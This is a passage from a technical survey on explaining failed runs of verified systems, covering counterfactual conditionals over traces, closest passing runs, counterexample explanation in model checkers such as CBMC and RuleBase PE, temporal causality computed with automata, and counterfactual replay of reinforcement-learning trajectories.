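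"Had the elevator eventually only moved down, it would eventually have stayed at the bottom" is true by this definition, and any run in the table can serve as the threshold. The choice of threshold matters for "had it eventually only moved down, it would still have moved up in step 1". This is also true, because the second run in the table can serve as the threshold, and every run at least as close keeps the actual move in step 1. The run that moves down forever is a counterexample, but it is farther away than the threshold, so it doesn't make the statement false.

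The same reasoning applies to steps 3, 5 and all the remaining odd steps. The elevator would still have made each upward move, considered individually. Yet no run includes all of those moves and eventually only moves down. An auditor who asked about each step in turn would be told every time that this action did not need to be different, although infinitely many actions had to change.

Lewis defined "might" in terms of "would". "If A had held, B might have held", written A ◇→ B, is true when A □→ ¬B is false. This means that some run satisfies A, and that for every run r satisfying A there is a run s ≤ r, at least as close to the failed run, that satisfies both A and B.

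When nothing satisfies A, every "would" statement is true and every "might" statement is false. If a system has no passing run, it is true both that the agent would have pumped had it met the specification and that it would not have. An auditor should therefore establish that some run passes before relying on any "would" statement about passing runs.

### Runs that no ranking compares

Lewis's similarity relation ranks any two worlds, though it may rank them as tied. The subset relation often leaves pairs unranked, and Finkbeiner and Siber use the same elevator to show the problem this causes. They ask whether, two steps after the start, the elevator would have been at the top if it had at some point moved up twice in a row.

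Changing a single downward move is enough to satisfy the supposition. If the elevator moves up in step 2, it goes from the bottom to the middle to the top in two steps. If it moves up in step 4 instead, it is back at the bottom after two steps and reaches the top later. (Finkbeiner and Siber's printed runs also change the next upward move to a downward one. This is unnecessary, since moving up at the top leaves the elevator there, and the conclusion is the same.) Neither run is closer to the actual run than the other, and no run except the actual one is closer than either.

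So the elevator might have been at the top at that moment, but we cannot say that it would have been. Lewis's definitions give the reverse. "Would" is true because the definition requires only one threshold run, and the run that changes step 2 can serve as that threshold. "Might" is false because the elevator does not reach the top in time in any run that satisfies the supposition and is at least as close as the run that changes step 4. With the step-4 run as the threshold, it is also true that the elevator would *not* have been at the top.

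This reversal is systematic. Two different runs of the elevator never tie under the subset relation, because runs with the same changes have the same actions and therefore the same floors. If, in addition, every run satisfying A has a closest such run at least as close as itself, Lewis's "would" and "might" swap their intended meanings. His "would" is true if B holds in *at least one* closest run, and his "might" is true only if B holds in *all* of them.

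For the tank, Lewis's "would" therefore supports all three of these statements about what the agent would have done if the tank had not overflowed: it would have left out only the first of the three pumpings, it would have left out only the second, and it would have left out only the third.

Finkbeiner and Siber therefore add two conditionals. "Universal would" requires a threshold at least as close as every run that satisfies A, so the test covers every direction of change. "Existential might" is true when "universal would" is false for ¬B. The table lists all four conditionals, using "A-run" for a run that satisfies A. Its last column gives the result for "at the top two steps after the start".

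| Conditional | Condition, if some A-run exists | Elevator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| would | there is an A-run r such that every A-run s ≤ r satisfies B | true |
| might | for every A-run r there is an A-run s ≤ r that satisfies B | false |
| universal would | for every A-run r there is an A-run s ≤ r such that every A-run q ≤ s satisfies B | false |
| existential might | there is an A-run r such that for every A-run s ≤ r there is an A-run q ≤ s that satisfies B | true |

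If no A-run exists, both versions of "would" are true and both versions of "might" are false.

The new conditionals agree with Lewis's wherever the similarity relation ranks every pair. Let r be a threshold in Lewis's sense and let s be any other A-run. If s is at least as close as r, then s is also a threshold, because every run at least as close as s is also at least as close as r. If s is further away, r is a threshold closer than s. Either way, s has a threshold at least as close as itself, which is what "universal would" requires. Conversely, if every A-run has such a threshold, then at least one threshold exists, and Lewis's "would" is true. The two "might" conditionals therefore agree too, since each is defined from its "would".

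For the tank, an auditor can use the new conditionals to report that, had the tank not overflowed, the agent *would* have pumped exactly twice, because it does so in all three closest passing runs. The specification leaves open which pumping to omit, so the agent *might* have left out the first, the second or the third.

Describing the closest runs by a property they share becomes more valuable as their number grows. Suppose an agent pumps in every step and the specification forbids pumping twice in a row. A passing run is closest when changing any idle step to a pumping step would break that rule. There are infinitely many such runs, since the agent can idle for one or two steps between pumpings and vary the pattern forever. No tool could list them all, but in every one the agent pumps at least once in any three consecutive steps.

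### The weakest supposition that works

A true conditional can contain unnecessary suppositions. For example, it is true that if the elevator had moved up in steps 1 and 2, it would have been at the top two steps after the start. But the elevator did move up in step 1, so it is enough to suppose that it moved up in step 2.

For each of the four conditionals, Finkbeiner and Siber define a minimal version. It is true if the ordinary version is true but would be false with any strictly weaker supposition. They call it minimal because a weaker supposition covers more runs and so takes less change to satisfy.

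With "universal would", the weakest supposition that puts the elevator at the top in time is that it moved up in step 2. Any weaker supposition would admit a run that keeps the actual downward move there. Every run closer than that one keeps the move too, and none of them is at the top in time. (Finkbeiner and Siber write the supposition as "it moved up in step 2 or was at the top two steps after the start", but the second half adds no run, because the elevator can't be at the top so early without moving up in step 2.)

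The weakest supposition under which the tank would not have overflowed is that the agent did not pump in at least one of the first three steps. The negation of this supposition, "the agent pumped in each of the first three steps", is the cause of the overflow under Carelli and colleagues' definition.

With "existential might", minimality can leave an explanation with no content. In one of the runs that differ from the actual run in a single action, the elevator is at the top in time. The weakest supposition under which the elevator might have been at the top is therefore that *anything at all* had been different. So minimality helps diagnosis when combined with "universal would", but can be worthless with "existential might".

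Finkbeiner and Siber prove that each minimal conditional is equivalent to a condition that refers only to runs, so minimality can be checked without considering every possible supposition. A weaker supposition exists exactly when some further runs could be added to the current supposition without making the conditional false, so it is enough to look for such runs.

### Deciding a conditional by computer

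Finkbeiner and Siber show that a program can evaluate these definitions, even though they refer to infinitely many infinite runs. Their logic adds the four conditionals and their minimal versions to quantified propositional temporal logic (QPTL), an extension of LTL. Unlike LTL, QPTL can express "the elevator is at the bottom in some odd-numbered step", because a QPTL formula may introduce an auxiliary statement that is true in every second step and then refer to it.

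To check a conditional on a lasso:

1. Write QPTL formulas for the lasso, for the runs the system allows and for the similarity relation. The last of these formulas relates three runs: the actual one and the two under comparison.
2. Replace the conditional by its definition. "Universal would" becomes "for every run r there is a run s such that for every run q …".
3. Move these quantifiers to the front. The result is a formula of HyperQPTL, a logic that can describe several traces side by side.
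4. Give the formula to a HyperQPTL model checker. The formula for the system restricts the quantifiers to possible runs.

The last step always ends with an answer, because HyperQPTL model checking is decidable. Roughly, a finite automaton can read several traces in parallel and check how they relate. To handle "there is a run", we delete that run's track and let the automaton guess its entries. To handle "for every run", we build the automaton for the opposite condition, delete the track in the same way, and complement the result. In the end the automaton reads only the lasso, which has a finite description.

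Every switch between "for every" and "there is" requires another reversal, and each reversal can enlarge the automaton exponentially. The complexity of QPTL is non-elementary, meaning no fixed tower of exponentials bounds it, and each additional conditional raises it further in Finkbeiner and Siber's procedure. They suspect that a better translation exists, since separate conditionals don't depend on one another. For practical use, they suggest restricting the formulas to a fragment such as LTL, which has efficient model checkers for its many-trace version. They did not build a tool themselves.

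Narrower questions take much less computation to answer. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe report that verifying a given contrastive explanation is PSPACE-complete, like ordinary LTL model checking, so the memory it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

The 2023 logic does not allow a conditional inside a temporal operator or inside another conditional. It can express "had the elevator moved up in step 2, it would have reached the top", but it cannot express such a claim about every moment of the run. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* removes this restriction with a logic called YLTL, which also includes operators for the past and for what an agent knows. YLTL can express the requirement that whenever the elevator is at the top, it would not be there had it moved down in the previous step. Every run of the elevator meets this requirement.

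Finkbeiner and Siber prove that YLTL is decidable for finite-state systems by translating it into a first-order logic whose variables stand for positions on traces. This logic can state that one position comes before another on the same trace, or that two positions on different traces have the same number. The complexity is again non-elementary and grows with the depth of nesting. YLTL also lacks QPTL's extra expressive power, so it again cannot express the statement about odd-numbered steps.

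### Why safety specifications have closest passing runs

Many audits can avoid most of this machinery. If the system has finitely many states, the specification is a safety property, and similarity is the subset relation on inputs, then for every passing run there is a closest passing run that is at least as close to the failed run. Carelli and colleagues do not state this result, but it follows from two facts in their paper. First, safety properties are exactly the closed sets of traces, meaning that if traces in the set agree with some trace on longer and longer beginnings, that trace is in the set too. Second, in a finite-state system, the runs at least as close as a given run also form a closed set.

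The derivation removes unnecessary changes one at a time:

1. Take any passing run and list its changes to the inputs in order of time. The list may be infinite.
2. Consider the first change. If some passing run leaves it out and makes no change that is not on the list, strike it off. Otherwise keep it.
3. Treat each later change in the same way, but consider only passing runs that also leave out everything already struck off.
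4. After any finite number of decisions, at least one passing run respects them all. Pick one such run for each number of decisions. Since the system has finitely many options in each step, infinitely many of the chosen runs begin with the same step, infinitely many of those also share the second step, and so on. Following these shared steps gives a limit run, and the system can produce it because each of its steps is one the system can take.
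5. Every finite beginning of the limit run is also the beginning of a passing run. Violating a safety property takes a finite beginning that no continuation can repair, so the limit run passes.
6. The limit run makes only changes that we kept. Suppose some other passing run made only some of these. Take a change that it leaves out. When that change came up for decision, this other run would have been a reason to strike it off, so we would not have kept it. Hence there is no such run, and the limit run is a closest passing run.

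In the tank example, the procedure starts from the run in which the agent never pumps, which leaves out the pumpings in steps 1, 2 and 3. A passing run can include the first pumping, and the second as well, but not all three, so the procedure ends with the run that leaves out only the third. Considering the changes in reverse order would have led to the run that leaves out only the first. Both runs are closest, so a tool that always worked forwards in time would favour late repairs, much as prefix distance does.

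The argument also covers repairs that need infinitely many changes, such as the one for Frenkel and Rutman Moshe's arbiter, which passes only if user 1 never requests anything. In that case the procedure can't remove any of the changes.

The derivation also works for a system with infinitely many states, provided it has finitely many possible starting states and finitely many options at each step. Without such a limit, a closest run may not exist. For example, a machine might either raise an alarm at once and run forever, or pick a hidden whole number at the start, run for that many steps and then stop for good. If the failed run is the one with the alarm and the specification is "no alarm", then for every passing run there is a longer one that comes closer to the failed run, so none is closest.

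With this result, an auditor can return to the simple reading of "universal would", in which "Had the specification been met, B would have held" is true exactly when B holds in every closest passing run. The auditor doesn't need to search for thresholds. Only the supposition has to be a safety property, so B can be any property. When the question is whether a suspect caused the failure, the supposition is that the suspect was absent, which may not be a safety property even if the specification is. For example, "The agent did not pump in step 2" is a safety property, but "The agent stopped retrying for good at some point" is not, and there may be no closest run that satisfies it.

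### When the specification says "eventually always"

Applying the same procedure to F G d shows where safety is essential. Start with the elevator that moves down forever. The procedure can restore the upward move in step 1, then the one in step 3, then the one in step 5, and the run still satisfies F G d each time. Continuing this way removes every change, and the limit is the actual run, which violates F G d even though each of its finite beginnings can be extended to a run that satisfies it.

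The word "eventually" does not by itself prevent a closest run from existing. If a specification requires only that something happen at some time, a system that accepts every input can return to the actual inputs once it has happened. Only finitely many changes remain, so removing the unnecessary ones ends in a closest run. A closest run may not exist when the specification combines "eventually" with a lasting requirement. An example from Carelli and colleagues translates into a rule that an agent must shut down at some point and never restart. If the agent in fact ran forever, each passing run shuts it down after some number of steps. A later shutdown is always closer, so no passing run is closest. Without the ban on restarting, closest runs would exist, each with the agent off for a single step.

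Adding a deadline to the specification restores a closest passing run. For example, "The agent must shut down by step 10 and never restart" is a safety property, and its closest passing run shuts the agent down in step 10. But this only repeats the deadline and doesn't show that the agent had a better reason to stop in step 10 than in step 4.

Cutting the log short has a similar effect. There are only finitely many runs of a given length, so closest ones exist whenever any run passes. On a log of 101 steps, changing the elevator's last move is enough to satisfy "from some step on, only down". On a log of 100 steps, the last move is already down, so the failed run counts as passing. If a diagnosis involves the last few entries of a log, repeating the search with a longer log shows whether the cut produced it.

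A different measure of similarity doesn't help much. Under Hamming distance, every run that satisfies F G d is infinitely far from the actual run, so they all tie as closest. Similarity relations built to satisfy the limit assumption can be almost as coarse. Under prefix distance, there is still no closest run, because delaying the elevator's final descent always gives a closer one.

The more promising approach is to report a property instead of a run. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe meet the same difficulty with sufficient reasons. Suppose that user 1 of their arbiter requests in every step, and the effect to explain is that user 1 receives infinitely many grants. Any infinite set of these requests guarantees the effect, and still does after its earliest request is removed, so no such set is minimal. They therefore describe the reason as "user 1 requests infinitely often", and prove that a weakest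 property of this kind always exists and is unique. Carelli and colleagues derive a cause of the same form for the agent that never shut down: the agent was running infinitely often, meaning it never stopped for good. No single step was the mistake, so naming one would mislead the auditor.

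## Explaining a model checker's counterexample

A model checker's counterexample is easier to explain than most failures, because the checker has a complete model of the system and can search all the runs the model allows. The earliest tools used that search to return a nearby successful run. IBM's later method needed less computation and marked the entries in the failed trace that mattered to the failure. The most recent tools return a property of the inputs, which works even when no closest passing run exists.

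### Finding the nearest successful execution

Groce and colleagues added their tool to CBMC, a model checker for C programs. CBMC writes out each loop a fixed number of times and checks only executions that stay within that limit. It also gives each assignment its own variable, so two assignments to x produce two variables. Every execution then becomes a list of values for the same variables, whichever branches it takes, and the program becomes a set of equations relating those variables. A counterexample is a solution of these equations that violates the specification.

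The search for the closest passing run reuses these equations:

1. Require the specification to be true instead of false.
2. For each variable, add a marker that is 1 if the variable's value differs from its value in the counterexample, and 0 otherwise.
3. Have a solver find the solution with the smallest sum of markers.

The sum is the Hamming distance between the two lists of values. If a passing run needs more loop repetitions than the counterexample, each extra variable counts as one difference. Once the tool has found a passing run at distance d, a run that adds d or more variables can't be closer, so the tool only has to search runs that add fewer than d.

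One example is a program that finds the smallest and largest of three numbers and then checks that the smallest is not greater than the largest. One line wrongly stores the second number as the largest when it is smaller than the smallest so far. With inputs 1, 0 and 1, the largest becomes 0 while the smallest stays 1, so the check fails. The closest passing run the tool found has inputs 1, 1 and 1. It differs from the failing run in 5 of 17 variables, including the condition that guards the faulty line, so the passing run never executes that line.

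The explanation leads to the faulty line, but that line is the same in both runs. The search can vary only the inputs and what follows from them, so it can expose a fault in the code only by finding a run that avoids the fault.

This distance also counts consequences, unlike the measures that count only inputs. Suppose a C program stored the tank's level after every step. Each of the three smallest repairs leaves out one pumping and changes the level from step 3 on. Leaving out the second pumping also changes the level after step 2, and leaving out the first changes the levels after steps 1 and 2. The tool would therefore report leaving out the third pumping as the only closest repair, because a later change has fewer consequences.

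### Removing irrelevant differences

Groce and colleagues run a second optimisation, called ∆-slicing, to remove differences that are irrelevant to the violated specification. Each value that differed between the two runs may now be either what it was in the failed run or what it was in the passing run. If it keeps the passing run's value, that value must still follow from the others by the program's equation. Values that were the same in both runs stay fixed, and the solver again searches for the fewest differences that make the specification true.

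In their example, x, y and z start at 1. If the first input is positive, the program adds 5 to x, 6 to y and 4 to z. If the second is positive, it adds 6 to x, 5 to y and 4 to z. The specification requires x or y to be below 10. With both inputs positive, x and y reach 12 and z reaches 9, so the program fails. In the closest passing run the tool chose, the second input is 0 and the final values of x, y and z are 6, 7 and 5.

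Slicing drops the change in z, which the specification doesn't mention. It also drops the change in either x or y, because one value below 10 is enough. The program couldn't produce the resulting run, in which y is 7 and x is still 12, so Groce and colleagues use it only to select differences from the genuine passing run. The tool can exclude each selection it finds and search again, which here gives one explanation based on x and another based on y.

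### Results on an aircraft system and an operating system

The first case study used part of TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on US commercial aircraft. The component has 173 lines of C and comes in 41 faulty versions, but the available specification could detect only five of them. One version has > where the correct program has ≥. The rule it breaks has the form "if A, then not B". The first closest passing run changed an input so that A became false. The rule then held regardless of B, and the explanation did not include the faulty line.

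Groce and colleagues then added the assumption that A holds and ran the tools again. In the new passing run, one input was 504 instead of 500, and the first computed value to change was on the faulty line. The two quantities compared on that line were equal in the failed run, which is the only case in which > and ≥ give different results.

Four of the five versions needed this kind of assumption. A tool could add it automatically whenever the specification has the form "if A, then B" and A is false in the passing run. One of the four also needed the assumption that TCAS was switched on, because switching it off was a smaller change than any useful repair. Only someone who understood the software could have supplied this second assumption.

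Groce and colleagues scored each explanation by the share of the program that a reader could leave unread while looking for the faulty line. They assumed a reader who starts from the reported lines, follows the program's dependencies outward and recognises the faulty line on sight.

| Report given to the reader | Average score, five TCAS versions |
| --- | --- |
| the counterexample itself | 0.42 |
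| differences from the closest passing run | 0.61 |
| the same after slicing | 0.18 |
| sliced, with assumptions where needed | 0.91 |
| search for the fewest relevant differences | 0.26 |
| the same, best result with or without assumptions | 0.55 |

Without assumptions, slicing lowered four of the five scores to 0. Those explanations had included the faulty line only by accident, because so much of the program depends on its inputs, and slicing removed that line. When slicing leaves nothing that could be a fault, Groce and colleagues take this as a useful warning that the passing run was a poor comparison. The score of 0.91 reflects both the tool and a well-informed user, and it comes from only five faults in one short program.

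The last two rows of the table come from trying to combine both optimisations by searching directly for the passing run with the fewest relevant differences. For the version with the wrong comparison, this search found a run in which the other aircraft had different equipment, so TCAS computed no advice. Very few of the changes mattered to the rule, but the run as a whole was radically different. The ordinary distance also counts consequences, which is useful here because switching off a system changes many values and so counts as a large change.

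The second case study examined 2,987 lines of µC/OS-II, an operating-system kernel for small devices. CBMC found an error that was not on the developers' list of known problems. The kernel must not release a lock twice without reacquiring it. One branch released the lock but lacked the return statement that should have followed, so execution continued to a second release.

The explanation was four lines long, compared with more than 450 for the counterexample. According to the explanation, the error would not have occurred if the condition at the start of that branch had been false, which narrowed the search to four lines of code. Comparing runs could not have identified the missing statement itself. Finding the counterexample took 44 seconds, and explaining it took another 62.

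The explanation scored 0.99 on the usual measure and the raw counterexample scored 0.97, so this measure hardly distinguishes between reports on a long program. When Groce and colleagues instead measured how much reading the explanation saved compared with the counterexample, it scored 0.81, and a perfect explanation would have scored 0.95.

### Marking entries on the trace

The engineer who runs a model checker on a hardware design often did not write the design. Before anyone debugs the design, this engineer needs to see where the trace breaks the specification, which can be hard when the formula combines several signals over time. *Explaining Counterexamples Using Causality* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 2009) describes how IBM's verification tool RuleBase PE marks the relevant places with red dots.

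One way to explain a counterexample is to treat its trace as a table with a row for each basic statement and a column for each step. An entry is a candidate if its value works against the specification, for example if it is false where the specification needs it to be true. A candidate is critical if flipping it alone removes the violation from the part of the trace that ends at the first failure. A candidate is a cause if flipping some other candidates first makes it critical, provided the specification still fails after those flips.

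The formula G (a ∧ b ∧ c) shows why the extra flips are necessary. If a, b and c are all false in the first step, the formula still fails after flipping any one of them. But once b and c are flipped to true, whether the formula fails depends on a, so a is a cause. The same reasoning applies to b and c, and the tool marks all three.

Finding the exact set of causes is NP-complete, which makes a method that is fast in every case unlikely. The tool therefore uses an approximation that works its way down the formula and follows only the parts that are false:

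- If "A and B" fails, it collects the entries responsible for whichever parts fail.
- If "A or B" fails, both parts fail, and it collects entries from both.
- If G A fails, it goes to the first step at which A fails and continues there.

The result always includes every cause but may also include other entries. The computing time grows in proportion to the length of the trace and the size of the formula. For a formula whose only time operator is G, marking 5,000 steps took less than 2 seconds, while a more complex formula took 70 seconds on 1,000 steps. The marks were exact in all the experiments based on real specifications. Beer and colleagues report that users rely on the dots and understand traces much faster with them, but give no measurements.

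The method does not use the system. On the tank's failed run, it would put a single dot on e in the fourth entry, where the overflow first appears. The dot shows where the specification fails but gives no information about the pumping.

As with three pumpings marked in red, the dots can't show how the marked entries work together. If we replace "and" with "or" in the example, giving G (a ∨ b ∨ c), the tool still marks all three entries in the first step. All three have to change under the original formula, but changing any one of them is enough under the new one.

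Loops cause a similar ambiguity. Suppose p is false at every step. The approximation marks every step of the loop for both F p ("p at some time") and G F p ("p infinitely often"), so the marks don't show whether a single p would satisfy the formula or infinitely many are needed. By the exact definition, no entry causes the violation of G F p, because flipping one entry cannot turn finitely many p's into infinitely many. *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* makes the same objection to marked events in general, because an event marked inside a loop might matter once or on every repetition.

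### A property as the cause

*Temporal Causality in Reactive Systems* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2022) uses formulas instead of marks. It defines a cause as a property of the inputs and an effect as a property of the outputs, so "p at some time" and "p infinitely often" are different causes.

They also prove that no property of individual runs can express whether something is a cause. Their proof compares two systems that can produce the same run, in which the output e appears from the second step on. In one system e appears whatever happens, while in the other the input a in the first step would have prevented it. The absence of a in the first step is therefore a cause of e only in the second system. A tool given only the trace and the formula cannot distinguish the two cases.

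*Synthesis of Temporal Causality* states the three requirements for a cause in their exact form. When the effect is the violation of a specification, the runs that avoid the effect are the passing runs. A set C of input sequences is then the cause if it meets these conditions:

- SAT: every run with the actual inputs fails, and the actual inputs belong to C.
- CF: for every input sequence outside C, there is a sequence outside C that is at least as close to the actual inputs and with which the system can pass.
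- MIN: no smaller set contained in C meets SAT and CF.

CF, the counterfactual condition, covers cases where alternative runs get ever closer to the actual run without any being the closest. The 2022 definition could not handle these cases. Both versions can also use contingencies, which hold some outputs at their actual values.

The central theorem removes the need to search for candidate causes. It shows that an input sequence belongs to the cause exactly when every run that is at least as close to the failed run as that sequence is also fails.

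The theorem follows from the three conditions. Let U be the set of all input sequences that are at least as far away as some passing run.

1. By CF, everything outside a cause C is in U. So C contains at least everything outside U.
2. The set of everything outside U meets CF. Each sequence in U has a passing run at least as close as itself, and that passing run is also in U.
3. This set also meets SAT. By assumption, all runs with the actual inputs fail, and no other inputs are as close to the actual ones as they are to themselves. The actual inputs are therefore not in U.
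4. If C contained anything more, this smaller set would meet the same conditions, and C would violate MIN. So C is exactly the set of everything outside U.

It follows that an effect never has two different causes on the same run, though the single cause can involve many events.

For the tank, take any run that omits at least one of the first three pumpings. A run that omits only one of the pumpings it omits meets the specification and is at least as close to the failed run under the subset relation, so the original run is not in the cause. Now take any run that includes all three pumpings. Every run at least as close to the failed run also includes all three and therefore overflows, so this run is in the cause. The theorem thus gives the cause already found for the overflow, written p ∧ X p ∧ X X p in LTL.

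This formula summarises all the closest repairs. The closest passing runs are the nearest sequences outside the cause, and each breaks one of the cause's three conditions. For a safety specification and the subset relation, every run outside the cause includes all the changes made by at least one closest passing run, so the summary is complete.

The cause covers only a small fraction of the ways to overflow the tank. The tank also overflows if the agent pumps in steps 1, 3, 4 and 5, but not pumping in steps 4 and 5 gives a closer run that passes. If a second pump could have filled the tank but stayed off, the cause does not mention it.

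The summary depends on the measure of similarity. Under Hamming distance, a passing run exists at distance 1, and no run other than the failed one is closer. The cause would then contain only the failed run, and the explanation would only restate what the agent did. The definition excludes Hamming distance by forbidding ties between different input sequences. But any measure that ranks every pair of runs has a similar problem, because a single nearby passing run removes all more distant runs from the cause.

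Even with the subset relation, a cause may merely restate the violation. This happens with the earlier example of an agent that pumps in every step despite a ban on pumping twice in a row. A run gets closer to the failed run only by replacing idle steps with pumping, so if a run breaks the rule, every closer run breaks it too. The cause is then "the agent pumps twice in a row at some time", which the auditor already knew. Temporal causality is more informative when the specification concerns outputs and the system determines how those outputs follow from the inputs.

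### Computing the cause with automata

*Synthesis of Temporal Causality* turns the theorem into an algorithm based on Büchi automata, which are finite automata that accept an infinite sequence if they can pass through an accepting state infinitely often while reading it. The algorithm takes a finite-state system, a failed run in the form of a lasso, and automata for the effect and the similarity relation. It tracks the actual run, a closer run and a farther run side by side.

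1. Build an automaton that accepts the three tracks if the closer run is at least as close to the actual run as the farther one. For the subset relation, one state is enough. At each step, it checks that wherever the closer run differs from the actual one, the farther run differs too.
2. Apply the effect's automaton to the closer track and complement it, so that it accepts only when the closer run avoids the effect.
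3. Intersect the two automata. The result accepts three tracks when the closer run passes and is at least as close as the farther one.
4. Combine the result with the system, so that the closer track has to be a run the system can produce. Then delete that track and let the automaton guess it. The automaton now accepts a pair of tracks if *some* passing run is at least as close as the farther one.
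5. Complement this automaton. It now accepts the pairs for which *no* such passing run exists.
6. Fix the first track to the actual run and delete it. The automaton that remains reads input sequences and accepts exactly those in the cause.

In the tank example, suppose the farther track contains the run with pumpings in steps 1, 3, 4 and 5. In step 4, the automaton can guess the closer run with pumpings only in steps 1 and 3. The tank never overflows in this closer run, which differs from the actual run only in step 2, where the farther run also differs. Step 5 therefore excludes the farther run from the cause.

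Each complementation can make the automaton exponentially larger. In the worst case, the final automaton's size is doubly exponential in the size of the effect's automaton and exponential in the number of system states, but only linear in the length of the lasso. If the final automaton accepts nothing, the effect has no cause, as with the tank whose pump could jam.

### Experiments with arbiters and faulty circuits

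A prototype called CORP implements this algorithm. *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* first tested it on arbiters with up to four clients, all of which requested the resource in every step. The experiments compared the subset relation with an extended version that satisfies the limit assumption. The extended version also requires the farther run to agree with the closer run on every input where the closer run differs from the actual run infinitely often.

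The results for four clients are below. Here r₀ and g₀ are the requests of client 0 and the grants it receives.

| Arbiter | Effect | Cause | Extended relation | Subset relation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| grants in turn, ignoring requests | F g₀ | true | over 60 s | 0.11 s |
| always prefers another client | G ¬g₀ | that client requests in every step | over 60 s | 0.11 s |
| grants only on request | F g₀ | F r₀ | over 60 s | 0.11 s |
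| grants only on request | G F g₀ | G F r₀ | over 60 s | 33.22 s |

None of these four-client cases finished within the 60-second timeout with the extended relation, so dropping the limit assumption had a large practical benefit as well as a theoretical one.

The cause "true" in the first row means that the requests made no difference. Every run of this arbiter includes a grant to client 0, so the cause covers every run. This is valuable to an auditor because it shows that no change to the inputs could have prevented the effect and that any repair has to change the system.

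CORP finds the cause but doesn't necessarily present it in a readable form. In the last row of the table, it produced an automaton with 214 states, although a three-symbol formula describes the same cause. The researchers had to guess the table's formulas by hand.

The second experiment used circuits designed by a neural network, which receives a specification and predicts a circuit that should meet it. When the prediction is wrong, a model checker returns a counterexample. CORP computed the causes of these violations on counterexamples of length 2 to 16, and the resulting automata had 2 to 60 states. The computation was usually slow when a large formula was combined with a large circuit and a long counterexample, but a large formula alone did not make it slow.

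One specification was (i₂ U i₀) ↔ G F o₄. It requires the output o₄ to appear infinitely often exactly when the input i₂ stays on until the input i₀ arrives. CORP found this cause for its violation:

¬i₀ ∧ X (¬i₀ ∧ ¬i₂ ∧ X i₀)

i₀ was off in the first two steps, i₂ was off in the second, and i₀ was on in the third. Because i₂ was off before i₀ came on, the output should not have appeared infinitely often, but the circuit switched it on. Changing any one of these four inputs gives a passing run. For example, if i₀ is on in the first step, the specification requires the output and the circuit produces it. If i₀ is off in the third step, the output is neither required nor produced.

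As in the tank example, the cause combines several repairs of size one into a single formula. It shows which inputs trigger the defect, but not which part of the circuit is wrong. The C tool of Groce and colleagues could identify a line of code because it compared the program's internal values as well as its inputs. Counting only inputs gives a cleaner measure of similarity but doesn't locate the fault.

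The user gives CATS, an earlier tool, a formula with gaps, and CATS tries ways to fill them. This is certain to find a cause only when the effect uses no temporal operator except "next". On random systems with 10 to 1,000 states, CATS handled runs of length 2 but timed out on slightly larger problems. CORP also handled runs of length 10, and the size of these systems barely affected its speed.

Both tools can also check a cause that the user proposes. CORP does this by computing the true cause and comparing it with the user's. It took 0.11 seconds on each of six published test problems, while CATS took 0.72 to 22.84 seconds. The tests used small systems and did not measure whether the causes helped anyone find or repair a fault.

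### What kind of cause to expect, and how large

Carelli and colleagues asked whether a cause always belongs to the same class of properties as its effect. They used a standard classification of temporal properties:

| Class | Example | Is the cause always in the same class? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| safety | the client never receives a grant | yes |
| guarantee | the client receives a grant at some time | yes |
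| recurrence | the client receives infinitely many grants | yes |
| persistence | from some step on, the client always has a grant | no |
| obligation (a logical combination of safety and guarantee) | no overflow ever happens, or an alarm sounds at some time | no |

The arbiters in which requests matter provide an example of each class with a "yes". Another client *always* requesting caused "never a grant", a request *at some time* caused "a grant at some time", and *infinitely many* requests caused "infinitely many grants". The results hold for a wide range of similarity relations.

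The guarantee class matters most for audits. The violation of a safety property is a guarantee property. For example, "the tank never overflows" is violated if the tank overflows at some time. The cause of such a violation is therefore also a guarantee property, so an auditor can confirm that the cause is present from a finite beginning of the failed run's inputs, without knowing how the run continued. Avoiding the failure can still take infinitely many changes, as with Frenkel and Rutman Moshe's arbiter.

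The same work shows that the automaton for a cause can be very large. For safety, guarantee, recurrence and persistence effects, its size can be doubly exponential in the size of the effect. It can also grow exponentially with the system. A system with n states can require an automaton with roughly 2ⁿ states for safety and guarantee effects, and roughly 3ⁿ for recurrence effects. For a 30-variable controller, which has about a billion states, 2ⁿ has more than 300 million digits.

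Carelli and colleagues also found a somewhat faster construction for safety and guarantee effects. It uses automata on finite sequences, which are easier to complement than Büchi automata. But the lower bounds rule out any construction that always produces a small automaton. The causes CORP found in the neural network's circuits were far smaller than these bounds. For a large system, though, an auditor may have to choose between a complete cause that is too large to read and a single, short closest passing run that leaves out the other repairs.

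## Finding the smallest change to a reinforcement-learning trajectory

A model checker has a complete model, in which the inputs determine everything that happens. A reinforcement-learning agent usually acts in a partly random environment, and its log records the results of chance events but not the events themselves. To work out what would have happened after a different action, we have to make an assumption about those chance events.

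In one run of the tank whose pump jams one time in ten, the pump worked in the first three steps and the tank overflowed. If the agent had instead pumped in steps 1, 3, 4 and 5, the pause in step 2 would have returned the level to 0, so the tank would have overflowed only if the pump worked in steps 3, 4 and 5. For a new run, the probability of this is 0.9³, or 0.729. But in this run we know that the pump worked in step 3. If it would also have worked then in the alternative run, only steps 4 and 5 are uncertain, and the probability is 0.81. Explaining this particular failure requires the second figure, and therefore a reason to believe that the pump's random outcomes would have been the same in the alternative run.

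### Replaying a run in a simulator

A simulator's randomness usually comes from a random-number generator that starts from a number called a seed. The same seed and the same actions reproduce a run exactly, so an auditor who has the recorded seed can change one action, rerun the simulator and see the result.

This holds luck fixed only if every random number is used for the same source of chance in the same step. Suppose the tank's simulator draws a number only when the agent pumps. If the agent pauses in step 2 instead, the pumping in step 3 uses the number that originally decided step 2, and each later pumping uses the number that originally decided the one before it. A simulator avoids this by drawing a number for every source of chance in every step, even if the number isn't used.

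Even then, the answer can depend on an arbitrary choice by the programmer. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives an example. An action leads to states 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2. The simulator draws a number between 0 and 1 and gives each state an interval in that range whose length equals its probability. The run went to state 2, so the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. Another action would have led to the same four states with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If the intervals follow the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the same number now leads to state 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, it leads to state 4. Both simulators have the same probabilities, so no one could tell them apart from any amount of data.

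The replay gives the right answer by definition if the auditor only wants to know how a simulated test could have gone differently. But when the simulator stands in for a hospital or a road, part of the answer may come from the order in which someone listed the states.

### Inferring the luck from the log

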